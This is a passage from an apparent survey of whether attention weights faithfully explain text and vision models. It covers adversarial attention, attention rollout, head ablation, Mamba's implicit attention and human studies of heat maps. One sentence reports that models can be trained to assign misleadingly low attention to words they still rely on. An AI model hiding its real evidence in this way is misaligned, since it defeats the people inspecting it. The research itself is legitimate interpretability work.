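Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that substituted weights belong to no trained model. They also pointed out that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text. For a review of 179 words, the search can adjust 179 numbers to hold a single output steady, and nothing ensures that one attention mechanism could produce the weights found for all the texts. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the trained mechanism.

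*The elephant in the interpretability room* describes a more radical version of this objection, in which Grimsley and colleagues argued in 2020 that attention can't be a causal explanation at all. A causal explanation requires changing one thing while everything else stays the same, which they hold is impossible for attention in a deep network. That seems too strong for the models discussed so far. Their attention comes after the encoder, so changing the weights leaves the hidden states untouched, and the experiment does show how the output layer uses them. But it breaks the connection between the hidden states and the weights computed from them, which was Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint.

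Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the answer depends on whether an explanation is meant to be plausible or faithful. A second plausible explanation of a decision doesn't refute the first, and only human judges can say whether either is convincing. For faithfulness, they agreed that it matters whether many different sets of weights can produce the same prediction, and they designed four tests of their own.

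The table gives F1 scores for the four datasets that were kept. F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The simple network processes each word separately and averages the results using the weights listed.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
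| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

**Equal weights.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained LSTMs whose attention weights were always equal. On AG News and 20 Newsgroups this lowered F1 by less than one point, so they dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". SST was borderline. They are right that some tasks don't need attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* cites related findings by Vashishth and colleagues, in which equal weights made machine translation substantially worse, while random weights hardly affected text classification.

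But a model can rely on learned attention even when its task can be solved without it. Tutek and Šnajder trained a similar LSTM on 20 Newsgroups in the usual way, then made its attention weights equal, and F1 fell by 9.8 points. The model had adapted to its learned weights, although another model could have done without them. Someone explaining a particular model's decision needs the result for that model, so excluding datasets because a retrained model doesn't need learned attention may discard relevant cases.

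**Random seeds.** Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this variation by training eight models on each dataset. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST. On the diabetes data, the weights for negative summaries varied widely between runs, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there are less remarkable. This variation is also a problem for heat maps, since retraining the model may produce a different one for the same summary.

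**Frozen weights as a guide.** For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to the simple network, which had to use them in both training and testing. On all four datasets, the simple network did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself, by 5.4 points on diabetes and by 0.7 to 1.7 points on the others. They concluded that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary and contain some measure of each word's importance that is independent of the model.

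That is a fair conclusion about the words. The test is weaker evidence of why the LSTM made its predictions, because it measures how useful the highlighted words are to another network. The LSTM also computes its weights after processing the whole text, so the weights give the simple network some information about context.

### An adversary trained as a whole model

In the last of the four tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to copy the predictions of the first while attending to different words. Its loss for each text was

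$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original model, and KL another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are. A larger $\lambda$ rewards different attention more strongly. Every set of weights now comes from one trained mechanism that has to work for all the texts. With $\lambda=0$ the second model only copies, which shows how much the weights differ without any pressure.

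| Dataset | Copy only: JSD, TVD | Adversary: JSD, TVD | Adversary's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.098, 0.012 | 0.409, 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.056, 0.008 | 0.481, 0.017 | 0.942 |
| SST | 0.075, 0.032 | 0.514, 0.036 | 0.823 |
| IMDb | 0.043, 0.011 | 0.405, 0.014 | 0.906 |

These adversaries classify as well as the original LSTM. On IMDb, the average difference in prediction grew from 0.011 to 0.014, while the attention changed about as much as if 58% of the weight had moved to other words. With more pressure to diverge, the IMDb adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 and still had an F1 of 0.905. On diabetes, the same setting lowered F1 to 0.690, so the weights were harder to change there without hurting classification.

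Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that most of the results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They also showed that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy it is, because searching separately for each example changed the weights more, while changing the predictions less, than a trained adversary could. In one IMDb review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search put all the weight on one arbitrary word. The trained adversary could shift the weights only partly and left several words with weights above 0.1.

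They then used the adversary's weights to guide the simple network. The last row of the earlier table shows the results. On SST the F1 was 0.592, less than the 0.67 a classifier would get by always predicting "positive". Anemia was the outlier, with an F1 of 0.932. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the high share of positive cases and the small number of predictive words in them, which kept the adversary's weights closer to the originals. They took the other three results as evidence that attention weights capture something in ordinary training that an adversary can't easily reproduce.

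The IMDb result also supports the opposite side. The adversary that supplied those weights had an F1 of 0.905, but the simple network reached only 0.700 with the same weights. A trained LSTM can therefore classify reviews very well while its attention falls on words that are a poor guide to their sentiment. Presumably its encoder carries evidence from the rest of the review into the hidden states that get high weights. Ordinary training tends not to produce such models, but the architecture makes them possible, and you can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it is one of them.

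Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment and found it hard to draw conclusions from. An adversary that must copy another model's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and similar attention. If the weights do differ, they may be another good explanation, and nobody can tell a reasonable alternative from a misleading one without knowing which words are good evidence. The adversary is also a different network, so its weights may correctly explain its own predictions but have no bearing on the original model's.

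### What each side conceded

Part of the argument took place in blog posts. Pinter published the main objections after Jain and Wallace's paper appeared. Jain replied, and he and Wallace revised the paper. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) revisited the exchange in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*

Jain agreed that the attention mechanism, rather than a single set of weights, is the right thing to study. He then asked why papers print heat maps of a few examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. He admitted that the original paper had not made clear enough its assumption that an explanation must be faithful.

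Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, confirmed that very different weights can give the same prediction, though less often than others had claimed. They warned against drawing a general conclusion because the results vary with the task and the dataset.

By 2023 Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both searches had found adversarial weights, with different degrees of success, and that attention in an LSTM can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They still offered two readings of the results in which predictions changed quickly as attention moved. The weights may be hard to manipulate, or the changes may be too small, and the variation between random seeds too large, to support any conclusion. They also agreed that, without a known correct answer, researchers have to persuade others that their criteria are meaningful.

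Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace had meanwhile worked together on a different solution, which uses attention to select part of the text and then classifies that part. Because the selection comes first, the explanation is part of the computation.

### Training the weights to matter

Other researchers kept the usual order and tried to make the weights more faithful. Tutek and Šnajder blamed the training objective. A classifier is trained only to predict the right class, so nothing forces its hidden state at "film" to retain information about that word. They tested several remedies. One penalizes the squared distance between each hidden state and the vector of its own word, $\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$. Another hides 15% of the words during training and makes the network predict them from the context.

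They then replaced the trained models' attention weights with equal or shuffled ones. The table shows F1 in percent, and the change in points, for an ordinary LSTM and one with the distance penalty. Both use additive attention.

| Dataset | Ordinary: F1 | Equal | Shuffled | Penalty: F1 | Equal | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | −2.8 | −5.0 | 83.5 | −7.0 | −18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | −2.3 | −3.9 | 95.0 | −3.3 | −14.6 |
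| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | −9.8 | −14.1 | 91.4 | −39.7 | −43.2 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | −10.0 | −13.4 | 87.1 | −56.2 | −43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | −21.6 | −22.4 | 91.3 | −31.4 | −27.6 |

The penalty made the model depend much more on its attention weights and lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. The weights still affected the predictions of the ordinary LSTMs, where shuffling them lowered F1 by more than ten points on three of the five datasets.

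To see why, Tutek and Šnajder ran each hidden state through the output layer on its own. The weights sum to 1, so the score for the whole text is the weighted average of these separate scores:

$$\theta\cdot c+b=\sum_t\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t+b).$$

In an ordinary LSTM on AG News, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887. Almost any state is enough to produce the prediction, so it hardly matters how the weights are distributed. With the penalty, the average fell to 0.615 because the states of neutral words moved closer to the decision boundary. On IMDb it fell from 0.625 to 0.533. This shift may also inflate the drops in the table. If most states lie near the boundary, equal weights pull every text towards it, and a slight bias can then make the model assign most texts to the same class.

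The remedies may do less to make predictions depend on the attention weights when the encoder is deeper. In preliminary tests with three LSTM layers, the ordinary IMDb model lost only 1.2 points under equal weights, and the penalized model lost 7.6 points, down from 56.2 with a shallower encoder.

Tutek and Šnajder preferred fragile models because fewer sets of weights can produce their predictions. They acknowledged that this doesn't show that a large weight marks an important word, and called their method "by no means" foolproof. They defined a faithful map as one that highlights the words a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. A fragile model could depend heavily on its weights and still attend to words that no reader would choose.

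Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, added a score for each word in the vocabulary that is the same in every text. The average becomes

$$c=\sum_i \alpha_i\,s_{x_i}h_i ,$$

where $s_{x_i}$ depends only on the word $x_i$ and training adjusts it to the task. They hoped that a score free of context would offset the mixing in the hidden states. In the simplest version, they multiply the word's vector by one learned number and add up its entries. They tested this with two kinds of attention, five encoders and five datasets, and classification performance was generally similar to that of the unmodified models.

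For LSTMs, the method gave mixed results with raw attention weights. Deleting the top-weighted word flipped 4.8% of decisions with the simplest version of the method, fewer than the 6.2% without it. But when words were deleted in order of weight, the share that had to be removed to flip a decision fell from 56% to 48%. The gains were clear when words were ranked by attention weight multiplied by its gradient. Deleting the top word then flipped 12.8% of decisions instead of 8.3%, and the share of words that had to be removed fell from 44% to 20%. For the long anemia summaries, the average number of words that had to be removed, across all models, fell from about 220 to 44.

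The formula suggests a reason. Each word in the average is now multiplied by $\alpha_is_{x_i}$, so a map of $\alpha_i$ alone omits $s_{x_i}$, while the gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes it. The method therefore improves explanations that combine attention and gradients more than it improves attention heat maps.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also reported that their best ranking needed fewer deletions to change the prediction than Integrated Gradients and two other methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. However, they applied the other methods to models without the added scores. Those methods usually also improved when the models had the scores, so some of the advantage comes from using models whose predictions are easier to change.

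In *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, Rašajski and colleagues (2026) change the attention weights while training a model that analyses faces. For each input, they generate random weights, subtract the resulting output from the output with the learned weights, and train the model so that this difference predicts the correct label. The model's output then has to depend on its attention weights, and the learned weights have to work better than random ones. They could still work better for a reason that a viewer of the heat map wouldn't guess.

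*CAMAL* (2026) instead trains the attention of image models towards regions marked by humans, then checks the result by removing and inserting the most attended pixels. These changes affected the models' confidence more than that of a model trained with an earlier form of attention supervision. The check matters because an attention map trained to match human markings will look right even if the model does not use the marked region.

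Models can also be trained to give misleadingly low attention weights to words they still rely on, as Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020.

### What an unchanged output proves

If new attention weights leave the output unchanged, the prediction didn't require the original ones. This can happen for at least two reasons, which have opposite consequences for the heat map.

The input may be redundant. Suppose a review consists of "awful", "dreadful" and "boring", and each word has its own vector with the value −1. Every set of weights then gives an average of −1. If the model puts 0.9 on "awful", the heat map correctly shows that 90% of the average came from that word. But the word wasn't necessary, because the same weight on "dreadful" would have given the same average.

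Alternatively, the weights may not matter because the hidden states are alike. In "truly awful film", for example, no choice of weights can bring the average above −0.5. The evidence comes from "awful", and the weights have little to do with identifying it. A map that highlights "film" would be misleading, even though it correctly shows which state made up most of the average.

Both situations pass the same substitution test, but deleting a word and rerunning the encoder can distinguish them. Deleting "awful" from the redundant review leaves two negative words with unchanged vectors, so the prediction holds. Deleting it from "truly awful film" removes all the evidence and changes the states after the deleted word, so the prediction should change too. Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, kept the hidden states fixed when they altered the weights, so their interventions alone can't distinguish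 the two situations.

A question-answering example that Chaszczewicz reproduces from Jain and Wallace shows how hard it can be to judge changed attention weights by eye. In the text, John travelled to the garden and Sandra travelled to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The model attends to the second "garden". Moving the weight to the first one, where John went, leaves the answer almost unchanged. A reader would consider the first "garden" the wrong evidence, but the output layer only has to name a place, and both hidden states contain the right one. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore found such cases unsurprising.

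Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders is the best evidence on which cause dominates. The texts were equally redundant for all their models, yet decisions flipped far sooner without a recurrent encoder. Tutek and Šnajder's single-state predictions suggest the same. So when an LSTM text classifier's output doesn't change, the reason is often that the encoder has spread the evidence across its hidden states, which counts against treating attention heat maps as explanations. Redundancy in the text probably matters too, since the output does change on the diabetes task, where a few words are decisive.

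Redundancy should be more common in time series. A steady vibration repeats the same evidence in every cycle, so moving the weights from one stretch of the recording to another should often leave the prediction unchanged. This wouldn't make the weights unfaithful, but it would be a reason not to interpret a peak in the weights as the moment that decided the class.

Input-cell attention also needs a different intervention, because its weights shape what the LSTM receives at every step. Shuffling only the last set of weights in a series of 100 steps leaves the 99 earlier averages unchanged, and the memory cell may already hold enough information to classify the series. A full test would have to replace the weights at every step. That would also change the hidden states, so the test would measure the weights' effect on the whole recurrent computation instead of on a single average.

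## Transformers: combining weights across layers and switching heads off

Input-cell attention computes a new set of weights at every time step, and a Transformer computes far more. The standard BERT model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head computes a set of weights for every position, so a text of 100 tokens has 144 × 100 × 100 = 1.44 million attention weights. After the first layer, the vectors that a head averages already mix information from several tokens, so a weight doesn't belong to a single token. Anyone who wants a single heat map has to choose a rule for combining the weights across heads and layers.

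### Attention rollout

The best-known rule for combining attention weights across layers is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It first averages the weights over the heads in each layer. This gives one matrix $W$ per layer, with a row for each position and a column for each position it attends to.

A Transformer layer also adds its own input to the result of its attention. This residual connection lets a position keep its old vector even when all its attention goes elsewhere. Rollout represents it by adding the identity matrix $I$. The rows then sum to 2, so rollout halves them, and finally multiplies the layers together:

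$$A^{(l)}=0.5\,W^{(l)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A^{(L)}\cdots A^{(2)}A^{(1)}.$$

Suppose a model with two layers reads the text "awful film" and bases its prediction on the final vector at "film". With invented weights, the calculation is

$$W^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;A^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

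$$R=A^{(2)}A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.28\\0.44&0.56\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row is for "film". The second-layer attention weight from "film" to "awful" is only 0.2, but the rollout weight is 0.44, because the first layer had already mixed much of "awful" into the vector at "film". *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) expresses such a weight as a sum over paths. One path here stays at "awful" in the first layer and moves to "film" in the second, contributing 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The other moves to "film" in the first layer and stays there in the second, contributing 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

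The result depends heavily on the assumption that the residual connection carries half of each vector, which can't be checked from the attention weights. If it carried 90%, the share of "awful" would fall from 0.44 to 0.10.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to the output. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and adding up the paths gives "awful" 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 and "film" 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. These scores add up to more than 1, so they are no longer shares of a total.

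They tested both methods on a small six-layer Transformer that reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They compared each map with gradients and with the effect of replacing one token at a time with an "unknown" symbol. They also ran the gradient comparison on a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentiment. The table gives mean Spearman correlations.

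| Comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement, first layer | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Token replacement, last layer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, last layer | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients, last layer | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout does much better than the last layer's weights, but the first layer's raw weights do almost as well as rollout (0.69 against 0.71). On DistilBERT, none of the maps is closely related to the gradients. The success on verbs may therefore be partly due to the small model and the simple task, in which one noun usually determines the answer.

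Rollout needs a further correction in models that generate text, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. With three tokens, two layers and equal attention to every available token, rollout gives the last position shares of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The first token gets a larger share than the second, although no head gives it more weight, because more positions can attend to it. Summed input-cell weights favour early time steps for the same reason. Abnar and Zuidema advise normalizing for this before applying either method to such models.

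### Large weights on small vectors

Rollout also assumes that a weight of 0.5 means half of what a position receives. This fails when the averaged vectors differ in size. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues write the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector for token $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They propose replacing the weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ with the length of the whole term, $\lVert\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)\rVert$.

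The correction matters most for tokens that receive a lot of weight but contribute little, now called attention sinks. One example is BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.9 and its vector has length 0.1, while a word gets the remaining 0.1 and has a vector of length 2. The separator contributes 0.09 and the word 0.2, so the heat map ranks them in the wrong order.

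Across 992 texts from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between the weight on a separator and the length of its vector. Separators got very large weights, but their contributions were generally small. Clark and colleagues had earlier suggested that this happens because softmax weights must sum to 1. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight must go somewhere, and a token with a tiny vector affects the head's output least. Consistent with this explanation, they had also found that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

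In BERT, full stops and commas also received large weights but contributed little. In an LSTM, by contrast, a full stop may receive a large weight because it holds a summary of the sentence before it. A bright spot on a heat map can therefore mark a position that matters a lot or one that hardly matters.

BERT also discounts common words by giving them shorter vectors, which a map of attention weights doesn't show. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but a word's attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

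In a German-to-English translation model, the correction brought attention closer to word alignments made by people, lowering the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% for weights to 25.0% for lengths. The choice of which English word to match with the attention at each step had a bigger effect. These error rates come from matching it to the word the model has just read in. Matching it to the word the model is about to produce raised them to 47.7% for weights and 41.4% for lengths, so even with a good measure, a reader has to know which word each row of the map refers to.

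A vector's length still leaves out its direction, which matters because two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on later layers. For the simple classifiers discussed earlier, multiplying each attention weight by the output layer's response to the vector accounted for direction exactly. In a deep Transformer, many nonlinear steps follow, so researchers use gradients to approximate that response.

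### Adding gradients

Rollout and vector lengths give the same map for every output, so if a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" is identical to the map for "dog". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) makes the map depend on the class. It scores every head using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network while keeping the total constant. It then multiplies these scores by gradients for the chosen class, discards negative results and combines the layers.

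Grad-ELLM applies a similar idea to models that write text one token at a time. Huang and Chan describe it in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). For input token $i$ in one layer, the score is

$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\,v_{i,c}\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for the next token, $o_c$ is entry $c$ of the attention output, $v_{i,c}$ is the matching entry of the value vector, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The factor $\lambda_i$ isn't the attention weight. Huang and Chan found softmax weights too concentrated, so they rescale the scores behind them to run from 0 to 1. The method explains a prediction with ingredients of attention, but a good result for it would not vindicate the weights themselves.

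Their tests delete words at random, with probabilities that depend on the explanation's scores. One test removes high-scoring words and measures how much the output changes, and the other keeps them and measures how well the output is preserved. Huang and Chan noticed that an earlier version of these tests favoured methods with high average scores. On IMDb reviews, Grad-ELLM kept 62 tokens on average and DeepLIFT only 20, so Grad-ELLM's perturbed reviews contained more information. The new version adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

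With this correction, Grad-ELLM had the best average on the removal test for both the Llama and the Mistral language model. On one model it scored 0.919, compared with 0.768 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.779 for random scores. On the other, the scores were 0.520, 0.507 and 0.499, in the same order. The large gap on the first model comes entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions; over the other four datasets, raw attention averages 0.567 and Grad-ELLM 0.550. On the test that keeps high-scoring words, raw attention was slightly ahead on both models. Gradients are a reasonable correction in principle, but these results give little reason to prefer this particular combination.

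### Switching heads off

Each head adds its own term to the layer's output, so researchers can remove one head and leave the rest in place, a method called head ablation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this method to the dispute over attention as explanation. They argue that heat maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but only an intervention can establish what causes the model's behaviour. The simplest intervention is to set a head's output to zero and measure the loss of accuracy. Another is to replace the output with its average over a dataset, which keeps the inputs to later layers closer to those they received in training.

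Many heads can be removed with little loss in performance. In their review, Kadem and Zheng report that Voita and colleagues pruned 79% of the heads in a translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. They also write that removing any one of 17 of the model's 48 heads caused a substantial drop, which is hard to reconcile with a pruned model that would have kept only about ten. And they attribute rankings of BERT's heads to Serrano and Smith, whose experiments used recurrent and convolutional encoders.

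In a 2025 experiment that Kadem and Zheng summarize, Basile and colleagues altered heads to control what a model writes. They found the vocabulary directions that best reconstruct each head's output and used them to label heads by topic. Suppressing 32 heads labelled as toxicity-related reduced toxic text by 34% to 51%, depending on the benchmark, which was much more than suppressing random heads did. In a model that describes images, multiplying the output of colour-related heads by −1 removed colours from the descriptions, and multiplying it by 5 filled them with colour words. Removing heads related to countries made answers to geography questions worse but did not harm answers to other questions.

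The comparison with random heads makes it hard to attribute the drop in toxicity to general damage, so the experiment is good evidence that the chosen heads influence toxic output. But the researchers chose them by what they write into the network, not by where their attention goes, and the result gives no evidence that their attention weights point to the words that provoked the toxic output.

A head can affect a prediction even when its exact attention weights don't. For example, if a head attends to two tokens whose transformed values are both 1, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its output is 1. Setting that output to zero may change the prediction a great deal, but swapping the weights changes nothing, because the weighted average is still 1. If the head outputs 1 for every text, replacing its output with the dataset average also changes nothing, so the head can look important under one kind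 of ablation and unimportant under the other.

Conversely, removing a head may leave the prediction unchanged even when its weights point to the decisive word, because another head attends to the same word and passes on the same information. Kadem and Zheng describe backup heads that become active only when another head is missing, which would also hide the missing head's normal role. A single head may also serve several unrelated functions, in which case ablation shows that the head matters but not which function the prediction depends on.

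Testing a head's attention weights requires keeping the head and changing only where it attends, as Jain and Wallace did with their recurrent models. Even this test identifies a position in a layer rather than an input word. The learned combinations of heads described earlier avoid part of this problem because researchers fit them directly to the effects of deleting inputs, but a good combined map doesn't mean any single head's map is right.

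### Implicit attention in state-space models

Some newer sequence models have no attention weights at all, but researchers can derive something similar from their recurrence. A state-space model updates its hidden state with an equation that is linear in the previous state. In Mamba, the best-known example, one channel of a layer computes

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t,$$

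and the model calculates $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ afresh from the input at each step, which lets it retain some inputs and discard others. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024), Ali, Zimerman and Wolf substitute the first equation into itself until only inputs remain. The output becomes $y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\tilde\alpha_{i,j}x_j$, with

$$\tilde\alpha_{i,j}=C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar A_k\Big)\bar B_j .$$

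Ali and colleagues call the matrix of these numbers implicit attention. Its entries can be negative and don't sum to 1, so they aren't attention weights in the usual sense. The paper plots their absolute values, which hides whether an input raised or lowered the output. Each channel also has its own matrix, so there are far more to combine than in a Transformer. A small vision model of this kind has 384 channels per layer, compared with 3 heads in a similar Transformer.

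The product in the middle plays the same role as the forget gates in an LSTM. If $\bar A_k$ is always 0.9 and the other factors are 1, the four inputs of a short series are multiplied by 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the last output, as in the toy recurrent network discussed earlier. If the third input is a reset signal that lowers $\bar A_3$ to 0.1, these multipliers become 0.08, 0.09, 0.9 and 1. An LSTM's memory cell can't be separated as cleanly into contributions from each input, because the content it adds at each step also depends on the previous hidden state.

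Unlike the weights of input-cell attention, these entries reflect what happens to an input after it enters the state. The reset changes the ratio between the first input and the fourth from 0.73 to 0.08, whereas the ratio would stay the same with a single hop of input-cell attention.

But the entries don't depend on the state they follow, because $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ come from the layer's current input. In a single layer, an alarm can shrink the entry of an earlier pressure reading, but it can't raise the entry of a later one unless the reading is among the few close neighbours that the layer mixes together beforehand. It can in deeper layers, because the input there already contains information about the alarm.

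The matrix also understates the influence of inputs that act by changing its entries. The reset signal's entry of 0.9 measures what it added to the state, but not the effect of erasing the first two inputs. If the signal's value is close to zero, a map of contributions shows almost no contribution from it, even when removing it would reverse the prediction.

Several groups have tested whether implicit attention is faithful. Ali and colleagues blacked out the parts of photographs that their maps ranked highest and measured the remaining accuracy, where lower is better. Averaged over the share removed, accuracy was 17.3% for Mamba and 20.7% for a comparable Transformer with raw attention. When they removed the lowest-ranked parts first, where higher is better, Mamba did worse, with 34.0% against 40.8%. They suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, so we can't tell from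 these figures which model's maps are more faithful.

Comparing explanations of the same model avoids that problem. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) instead broke down the output of a whole Mamba block, including a convolution before the recurrence and a gate after it, both of which the implicit matrix omits.

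| Test | Implicit attention | Competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of photographs (higher is better) | 2.43 with rollout, 2.68 with gradients | 4.72, MambaLRP |
| Copying 50 tokens, average precision (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.86, LaTIM |
| Translation, alignment error (lower is better) | 0.84 | 0.46, LaTIM |

The score in the first row is the gap in the model's output between removing the least relevant parts first and removing the most relevant parts first. Random rankings scored about zero and Integrated Gradients scored 1.22, so implicit attention does carry information about the model, but less than the competing method extracts. The copying test is informative in another way, because the correct source of every copied token is known. The translation test compares the maps with an external alignment, so it is more a test of plausibility.

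MambaLRP treats $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, so it too gives an input no credit for changing them. This step raised its score on photographs from 0.14 to 4.72. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) does assign credit for such changes, by comparing each image with a reference image. It beat MambaLRP when the test replaced removed pixels with an average colour, but had no clear advantage when the test blurred them. Kakati and Puhan also found that the parts of their breakdown add up exactly to the change in the output but don't predict the effect of intervening on those parts.

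For recurrent models of this kind, the scores also depend on which output is used. In *X-VMamba*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) first measured each image patch's influence on the final state. The maps were brightest in the corners, where the model's scans of the image start and end, because influence shrinks with every step, much as gradients do in an LSTM. Their classifier averages the outputs from all steps, so they then measured each patch's influence on every output and added up the sizes. This restores the scores of early patches, but it also favours them, because they contribute more terms to the sum. They call their scores faithful by construction, but support them only with heat maps of medical images and the distributions of the scores, and did not check them by removing patches.

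## What people make of attention heat maps

Researchers draw heat maps for people to look at, so another way to test attention is to show people the maps and record what they think of them or can do with them. The results measure the gap between plausible and faithful explanations.

### Sensible maps that miss the key word

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a bidirectional LSTM with attention to recognize what one party thinks of another. Given "I respect my collaborator", with "I" as the source and "my collaborator" as the target, the model should predict positive sentiment. Annotators had marked the words that express each opinion, here "respect". Zhong and colleagues also trained a second version with a penalty for attention to words outside those marked. Accuracy on the MPQA dataset was 62.4% for the ordinary model, whose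 attention they call "untrained", and 68.7% for the second version, whose attention they call "trained".

Crowd workers compared heat maps from two versions of a model, one with trained attention and one with untrained attention, on MPQA sentences that both had classified correctly. In about 700 judgements, they found trained attention a sensible explanation 93.3% of the time and untrained attention 87.9% of the time. They preferred trained attention in 34.7% of cases and untrained attention in 18.0%, and the rest were draws.

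To check faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence the most. They then measured how hard it would be to find this word from the heat map. "Probes-needed" is the number of words a reader would have to check, starting with the largest weight, to reach it. "Mass-needed" is the total weight on the words ranked above it. Suppose the weights in "truly awful film" are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and masking "film" lowers confidence the most. A reader would check "awful" first and "film" second, so probes-needed is 2 and mass-needed is 0.67.

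On MPQA, finding the influential word with trained attention took 16.98 probes and a mass of 0.688. Zhong and colleagues expected random attention to need a mass of 0.5, so they concluded that the trained maps, though plausible, were worse than random at finding that word.

The baseline of 0.5 is right only if the weights are nearly equal. If one word in a 20-word sentence has 0.9 of the weight and the others share the rest almost equally, a word picked at random will on average have about 0.9 of the weight ranked above it. Trained attention should be concentrated on a few words, so chance is probably well above 0.5, and 0.688 may even be better than chance. The probe count doesn't have this problem, but a random order would also need 17 probes on average in a 33-word sentence, and Zhong and colleagues don't give the average sentence length. The "worse than random" claim is therefore doubtful,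 but the maps are still a poor guide, since few readers would check 17 words.

Trained attention did much better on GFBF, a dataset about who helps or harms whom. When the prediction was correct, finding the most influential word took 8.46 probes with untrained attention and 2.02 with trained attention. Training on just 100 marked examples produced most of this improvement. The marked passages in GFBF average fewer than two words, compared with more than four in MPQA. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer passages include words the model doesn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Training attention on human marks can therefore make it more faithful, but it failed to do so on MPQA, and the crowd workers' approval did not reveal the failure.

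### Predicting what the model will do

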